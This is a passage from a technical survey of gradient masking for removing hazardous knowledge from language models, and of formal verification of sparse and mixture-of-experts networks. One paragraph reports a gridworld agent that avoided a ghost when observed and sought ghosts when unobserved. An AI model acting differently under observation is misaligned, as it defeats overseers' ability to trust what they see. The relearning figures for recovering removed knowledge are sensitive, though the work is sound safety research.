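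The result was less clear-cut for a larger model. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and reserved 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers for 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was not limited to biology. They then repaired the model with a little general training and retrained it on two biology examples. The loss remained 0.18 above its original value on biology and only 0.03 above it on web text, so the removal was selective but much weaker than the initial increase of 1.69 suggests.

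Masks can also separate behaviours. In a 5-by-5 grid, an agent had to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could see which of the two it reached in only some episodes, and the agent knew in advance which squares they could see. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to seek out nearby ghosts when not. Cloud and colleagues gave the network two experts and used masks so that each observed outcome updated only the matching expert. Running on the diamond expert alone, with 5 per cent of the squares observed in training, the agent did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. The setting is very simple, and Cloud and colleagues point out that a network with one behaviour removed won't always act coherently.

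### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the error signal at the activations, which also distorts the updates of earlier layers and still lets some weights in the general region learn from the target data. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. They also train the general region to work alone:

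| Label of the text | Part of the network that runs | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Target subject | All of it | Reserved weights |
| Other subjects | All except the reserved weights | General weights |
| Uncertain | All of it | All weights |

Their larger model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. An automatic classifier supplied the labels, so passages of biology in articles on medicine or chemistry mostly went unlabeled.

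After the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted biology text worse than models trained without the biology articles, even those also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slows the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of 5 to 6 per cent of the compute. Filtering the articles out of the training data doesn't slow it, and the filtered models ended up slightly better at general text because they used the saved compute to train on it.

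To measure how much unlabelled text leaks into the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They hid the labels of a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. Filtering would by definition leak 100 per cent, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. English and Spanish share few words, so leakage might be higher between subjects that overlap more, such as biology and medicine.

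The Wikipedia model also had to resist relearning. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned it on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject:

| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

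RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of a subject. The model relearns the subject after little retraining, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Recovery after masking took two thirds as much text as the about 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data. Shilov and colleagues note that none of these methods stops someone from pasting the missing information into the prompt. They measured only the loss, because their models are too small for tests of dangerous abilities.

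### One module for each subject

Developers may want to remove different subjects for different users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each restricted subject beside the MLP in every layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, which always runs, and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the developer switches that module on. There is no router. During training, the label of the text determines which module runs and learns.

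The separation is deliberately incomplete, because text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but with some probability also updates all the shared weights. Roland and colleagues set this probability to 0.3 for a small model of children's stories and to 0.5 for a model with 800 million parameters. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but also leaves more knowledge of the subject in the model when the module is off. Deleting a module therefore can't guarantee complete removal, as it does in FlexOlmo.

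The measure of success is a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which that model had the same loss. The story model reached 0.95 on subjects whose module was on, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one subject it still reached 0.61 with the module off, but a model trained without that subject reached 0.65, so turning off the module removed the subject about as well as filtering did. Both ratios are high because most of what it takes to predict a children's story on one subject also appears in stories on the others.

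The 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues report that it matched models trained on filtered data, both in the knowledge it kept and in the knowledge it lost. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to filtering's, and the gap between models with and without a restricted subject widened with size. The study is the largest test of masks in a model trained from scratch, and the only one in this line of work to cover two orders of magnitude in size. Masking replaces five filtered training runs with one. The relearning test was mild, though, with about half a million tokens per subject.

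### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Starting from a finished model is harder because its knowledge is already spread over all the weights. Jin and colleagues, whose removable experts were described in the previous section, copy the eight experts in each layer that the model uses most disproportionately for hazardous text. Training on hazardous text then updates only the copies, while training on general text leaves the copies out and updates only the originals.

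The masks account for less of the drop in accuracy than the headline result suggests. In Intern-S2, one of the models tested, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on dangerous biology from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Deleting the same number of original experts at random barely changed accuracy, so the new experts held at least some of the knowledge, as intended. A clean-up with RMU, the method that was easily reversed in the Wikipedia test, then lowered accuracy to 29.6 per cent.

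Jin and colleagues nevertheless report that the removal lasts. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, their Qwen model's accuracy on dangerous biology rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent, compared with 44.1 to 78.3 per cent after RMU alone. But they fine-tuned their model with the new experts attached and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could have absorbed hazardous knowledge that returned. A developer can do this when training the model further before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, and the comparison doesn't show how quickly the knowledge would return if that person fine-tuned it. The instructions also contained no life science, so the experiment tested accidental recovery rather than a deliberate attack.

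### Choosing the connections or choosing the function

| | Penalties on connections | Gradient masks |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | A strength for the penalty | Labelled data and a region to hold it |
| What a module does | Unknown until someone tests it | Set in advance by the labels |
| Largest network | A few hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons | 5 billion parameters from scratch, 35 billion in a finished model |
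| Reported cost | From almost nothing to about 12% lower success | 5 to 6% more compute for selective gradient masking |

Gradient masks are clearly better than penalties for removing known dangerous knowledge from a large model. They work on models large enough to be useful, and a developer knows which weights to delete without having to interpret any of them. But the weights inside the reserved region are as dense as any others, so a mask shows where a model stores its knowledge of virology, for example, but not how the model uses that knowledge.

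Masks also can't isolate something that nobody thought to label. Penalties can in principle, as the Pong network's unexpected sensitivity to its opponent shows, and so can EMO's document pools, which need only the boundaries between documents. But penalties have their own scaling problem. Nobody has shown that penalizing long connections produces separate functions in a language model, where most tasks draw on the same grammar and facts. Even the small key task needed an input that both modules shared.

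Another difficulty is that labels mark a text's subject, not whether it is dangerous. A model learns about pathogens and ordinary biology from the same text. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology from their models, 57 to 75 per cent of the lost MMLU score came from ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15 per cent of the questions. A finer division would need labels that separate dangerous biology from the rest, and experts may disagree on where to draw that line.

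## Proving properties of sparse and modular networks

Almost all the evidence so far comes from running networks on samples. FlexOlmo's guarantee about deleted experts is an exception, but it doesn't cover how the remaining model behaves. A proof about behaviour specifies a set of permitted inputs and a property the output must have, then shows that no permitted input breaks the property. A program called a verifier can try to find such a proof by analyzing the weights. It returns a proof or a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or it fails to reach an answer in the time allowed.

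### Why undecided neurons slow a proof down

A ReLU neuron is on when its summed input is positive and off otherwise. Neurons that switch between these states make verification difficult. If every neuron stayed in one state, the whole network would be a linear function, which a verifier can check quickly.

If a neuron has weights 1 and −1 and its two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its sum lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the verifier has to branch, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. With a bias of 0.5, the sum would lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and the neuron would always be on. Such a neuron is stable and needs no branch. Ten unstable neurons give up to $2^{10}$ = 1,024 cases, and a hundred give up to about $10^{30}$. Good verifiers rule out many cases at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

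Sparse weights help because they narrow these ranges. If each input can move by $\epsilon$, the sum can move by at most

$$\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$$

Removing weights makes this smaller, unless the remaining weights grow to compensate. It also leaves fewer terms in the equations that the verifier solves.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks with this in mind. For each image of a handwritten digit, the verifier had to prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not change the answer. Each row of the table adds one step to the training in the row above:

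| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On deliberately altered images | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Removal of weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |
| Removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Penalty on undecided ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 seconds |

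The verifier had an hour per image in the top row, where it tried only 100 images, and two minutes per image in the other rows. Sparsity therefore made a nearly impossible verification task routine, with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the effect probably came from stability, since an L1 penalty reduces the sum that sets a neuron's range.

The last row uses the penalty $-\tanh(1+u\,l)$, where $u$ and $l$ are the upper and lower bounds on a neuron's sum. The penalty is −0.84 for bounds of 0.7 and 0.3, and almost +1 for bounds of 2 and −2, so training pushes the bounds to the same side of zero. Across three sizes of pixel change, this penalty alone made verification 4 to 13 times faster on digits and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on small colour photographs. A stronger penalty left 16 per cent as many undecided neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage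 point.

Accuracy fell much more on harder problems. On photographs, with the larger of two pixel changes, the share of images proved robust rose from 7 to 20 per cent, but ordinary test accuracy fell from 51 to 40 per cent. Larger networks were also harder to verify. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, a larger digit network resisted attacks slightly better than the small one, but the verifier could prove only 60 per cent of its images robust, compared with 81 per cent for the small network. Each of these proofs covers only inputs close to one test image.

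### What verifiers can take on now

The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) show that verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its tests change only a single pixel. The transformers are much smaller. Two vision transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced layer normalisation to make them easier to verify. The benchmark for classifying sentences uses a network of about 4,000 parameters.

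*MUC-G4* (2025) presents a way to reuse parts of a network's proof when verifying a compressed copy, such as a pruned one. This made verification about 14 times faster on average for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks and about 9 times faster for digit classifiers, but for some pruned networks the old proof didn't help. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) describes using a pruned copy of a dense network to search for inputs that fool the original, which can disprove a claim of robustness but not prove one.

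### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verifiers usually use only a network's weights and architecture, without an explanation of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an explanation shortens proofs about a network's performance. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

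The models solve the task in a simple way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs that accuracy over all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs is at least some value:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
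| Split the model into its three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the growth of attention with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof works because a model of this kind must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs. For (7, 20, 3, 12), the simpler inputs, such as (7, 20, 7, 12), keep the largest number, 20, and the last number, 12, and fill the other places with numbers from the original input, using at most three different numbers in total. Many complicated inputs share the same simpler input, so there are far fewer to check.

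The shorter proofs go further and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. The result is a proof because pessimal ablation sets each unexplained part to its most damaging value, rather than to its average as mean ablation does.

When a proof assumes the worst case for each part of a model separately, how loose the bound is depends on how the model is divided. Suppose that a score is the sum of $f = 10y$ and $g = -10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −0.1 or 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1. But minimising each part separately gives 0 for $f$ (at $y = 0$) and −10.1 for $g$ (at $y = 1$), which add up to a useless bound of −10.1. Because $g$ depends mainly on $y$, we can move its average for each value of $y$, $-10y$, into $f$, where it cancels the $10y$ and the bound becomes −0.1. In the last row of the table, which omits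 this step, the proved accuracy falls by half.

More faithful explanations also tended to give tighter bounds. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of a number, and at the same proof length, their bounds tended to be tighter for models where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, regardless of how it was found.

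The main obstacle is unexplained noise that accumulates. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and in their product the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the errors were small, but their explanation could not rule out that the errors combined in the worst possible way. For example, if the worst-case error is ten times the typical error at each of four steps, it can be 10,000 times the typical error at the end. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the proof useless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this problem but makes the proof longer again. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

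Weight sparsity should leave fewer errors to combine, but it doesn't eliminate them. The hand-simplified account of bracket counting left out components with 1,217 further edges because ignoring them barely changed the average loss. A proof would need to bound the worst-case effect of all these components.

Later work has extended the approach to MLPs, which the earlier models lacked, and to vision models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to bound an MLP's behaviour by going through the weights once instead of running the MLP on every input. With 10,000 inputs and 100,000 weights, this would take about 110,000 steps instead of a billion. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automatically search vision models for circuits that come with provable guarantees.

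The guarantee that Gross and colleagues prove is also limited, because an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent over all inputs allows errors on up to 4.7 per cent of them. The proof doesn't identify which inputs those are. For safety, one would usually want a proof that a particular kind of error never happens.

### When checks of the parts add up

An obvious way to verify a modular network is to verify each module separately and combine the results. Engineers already do this with larger systems and call it assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the rule that if one component has property $P$ whenever assumption $A$ holds, and another component guarantees $A$, then the two together have property $P$.

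Suppose that someone has proved that module B is safe for every input from 0 to 1, and that module A's output always lies between 0 and 1. If B reads only A's output, the combination is safe. Now suppose that training has left one stray connection into B, with a weight of 0.1, from a signal elsewhere in the network that can reach 5. B's input is then

$$\underbrace{[0,1]}_{\text{from A}} + 0.1\times\underbrace{[0,5]}_{\text{stray signal}} = [0,\,1.5]$$

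Both proofs are still correct, but they no longer combine into a proof about the whole network, because neither covers inputs to B between 1 and 1.5. B may well be safe in that range. Restoring the proof requires removing the connection, proving that the signal never exceeds zero, or verifying B again over the wider range. Observing that the signal stayed near zero on a million samples isn't enough.

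Separate checks can therefore be combined only if each one accounts for everything that reaches its module, and if the outputs proved for earlier modules fall within the inputs it assumes. This is a much stricter standard than having few connections between modules. Weight sparsity is most useful here, because stray connections in a dense model involve nearly every channel. Only 32 edges outside the string-closing circuit connect it to the rest of its network, and one could realistically bound the signals on those that lead into it.

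Modules in a transformer can also affect each other through normalisation, which divides every channel by the root mean square of all the channels. A wiring diagram can easily omit this route. If four channels hold (2, 0, 0, 0), the root mean square is 1, and a module that reads the first channel receives 2. If another module writes 2 to each of the other three channels, the root mean square becomes 2, and the reader receives 1, half its previous input, even though no edge connects the two modules. A module's contract therefore needs a bound on the whole stream as well as on the channels the module reads.

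Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a chain of this kind for a whole language model. Working one layer at a time, they prove how far the output of a post-hoc tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, can differ from GPT-2's own activations when words are swapped for synonyms. To join the layers, they would give each block of the model a box of permitted inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for every channel. A verifier would then show that everything the block can output fits inside the next block's box.

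They haven't yet done this for a complete model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the sets for which they have proofs are about five times too small. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven error by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 under synonym changes. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of the sentences in which they replaced a single word.

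Some tools join a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a language that lets a network verifier and a general-purpose theorem prover work from the same specification. These proofs treat the network as one component of a larger system, such as an aircraft or a vehicle, and don't divide the network itself into parts.

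### Four billion ways through one layer

A mixture-of-experts model looks as if it should suit this plan, because its experts are separate by design. But the router decides which of them run, so each choice of experts is in effect a different network. For a layer that chooses 8 of 64 experts, the 4.4 billion choices mentioned earlier come from

$$\binom{64}{8}=\frac{64!}{8!\,56!}=4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

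Two such layers allow about $2\times10^{19}$ combinations for a single token.

One benchmark in the competition, a database index, originally used a first network to choose which of several others should run. Its proposers found this switch inconvenient or impossible to verify with current tools, so they replaced the modular design with one larger network, trained so that they could verify the function.

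The switch also makes the output jump. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that the inputs at which two experts tie for the last slot take up no volume, but a tiny change to any input near a tie can replace one expert with another. How much this matters depends on how different the experts are. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) bounds how fast the output of a smoothly routed model can change. The bound has one term from the experts and another from the router, and it can become large if two experts disagree strongly at the boundary between them.

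A proof can avoid checking every combination, however, by bounding the router's scores over the permitted inputs, much as a verifier bounds a neuron's sum. An expert is certain to run if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of at least 56 others. It is certain not to run if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of at least eight others. If these bounds show that 6 experts always run and 53 never do, the remaining 5 compete for two places, which leaves only 10 combinations to check. Networks could be trained to have more settled experts, just as they could be for stable ReLUs. *L2R* (2026) tests a router with bounded scores, which chose the same top expert 98.5 per cent of the time after small random changes to its input, compared with 97.4 per cent for an ordinary router. The gain was small, and these figures are measurements, not bounds.

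Another way is to prove a property of each expert that also holds for any mixture of them. The router's weights are never negative and add up to at most one, so if each expert keeps some channel between −1 and 1, every one of the 4.4 billion combinations does too, and 64 proofs are enough. The resulting bound is loose, though. If 63 experts stay within ±1 and one can reach 10, the bound for the whole layer is ±10, even if the router never uses that expert on the inputs in question. This looseness accumulates from layer to layer, as it did in the proofs for the four-number task.

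Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, come closest to a guarantee for a routed language model, though theirs is statistical. The guarantee is that a text keeps its label, for example "positive review", after someone changes up to a certain number of words. They repeatedly hide a random fifth of the words and record how often each expert is among the most used. For a Qwen model with 60 experts, 4 of which run, they estimate 60 probabilities per layer instead of considering 487,635 possible sets of 4. They then try to show that the most-used experts will stay within a pool of 12, and that the model restricted to this pool keeps the label. No input passed when they required exactly the same experts.

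The table compares an existing method, which ignores routing, with the same method with these steps added, on 100 film-review sentences. A certificate is broken if an attack within the range supposedly proved safe changes the label.

| Model | Existing method: certified, then broken | With routing: certified, then broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94%, of which 33% | 64%, of which 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89%, of which 39% | 44%, of which 9% |
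| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94%, of which 36% | 38%, of which 0% |

A method that takes routing into account certifies fewer inputs but is right much more often. Its certificates are still not strict proofs, because each allows a 10 per cent chance of error. In one test on news articles, attacks broke 17 per cent of them, more than chance would readily explain. The certificates also apply to a majority vote over many partly hidden copies of a text, not to a normal run of the model. The method counts the experts that a sentence uses most, so a single token can still go to an expert outside the pool.

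### How close anyone has come with a language model

No published work appears to prove that a property of a weight-sparse transformer, as trained, holds for all its permitted inputs. The same is true of modular language models, except for guarantees like FlexOlmo's about what a module could have learned.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, has come closest to proving properties of weight-sparse models. Somani fitted small ReLU networks to imitate the quote and bracket circuits of Gao and colleagues on a limited set of simplified inputs, wrote a short program to explain each circuit, and had a solver search the set for any input on which the program and the imitation disagreed. The solver found none for the bracket program. The quote program had matched every example in the data, but the solver found an input on which the circuit and its imitation chose a single quote and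 the program chose a double one. The solver therefore caught a mismatch that testing had missed, but it checked the imitations rather than the sparse weights.

Somani also worked with a densely trained model of GPT-2's size. Here the proof covers actual weights, but only after extensive changes to the model. Somani removed the normalisation, used attention and activation functions that are easier to verify, and replaced an attention head with a short program. The resulting quote-closing circuit has three edges. A solver confirmed that it gives the right answer on 1,280 listed prompts, and still does when every channel at the end of the circuit changes by up to 0.01. Somani acknowledges that running the model would have been enough to check the 1,280 answers alone. The solver adds a check of the continuous range of changes around them.

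Searching for a circuit in the model without rebuilding it worked less well. A 17-edge quote circuit got 511 of 512 new prompts right, which would be excellent in most interpretability research, but a proof allows no errors. The bracket circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads. The model also had a second way of closing quotes, so a proof about the circuit does not prove the same thing about the whole model. When Somani disabled the two heads the search had picked out, the model still gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

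In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove more limited statements about attention, such as that the most-attended tokens stay the same across a small range of inputs. Such a proof would guarantee that what was observed on one prompt also holds for nearby inputs, but not for every prompt.

Checking every input of a weight-sparse model is infeasible, because 2,048 possible tokens and texts of 256 tokens give about $10^{847}$ inputs. Parts of the architecture also make verification harder. Gao and colleagues use GELU, a smooth activation function without distinct on and off states, so the argument about stable ReLUs doesn't carry over directly. Attention multiplies varying quantities together, which solvers handle badly. Keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at each location means comparing them, which causes the same jumps at ties as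 a router. Few of these features are essential to weight sparsity. Somani suggests combining weight-sparse pretraining with programs that replace attention heads, to see whether exact circuits then need less rebuilding.
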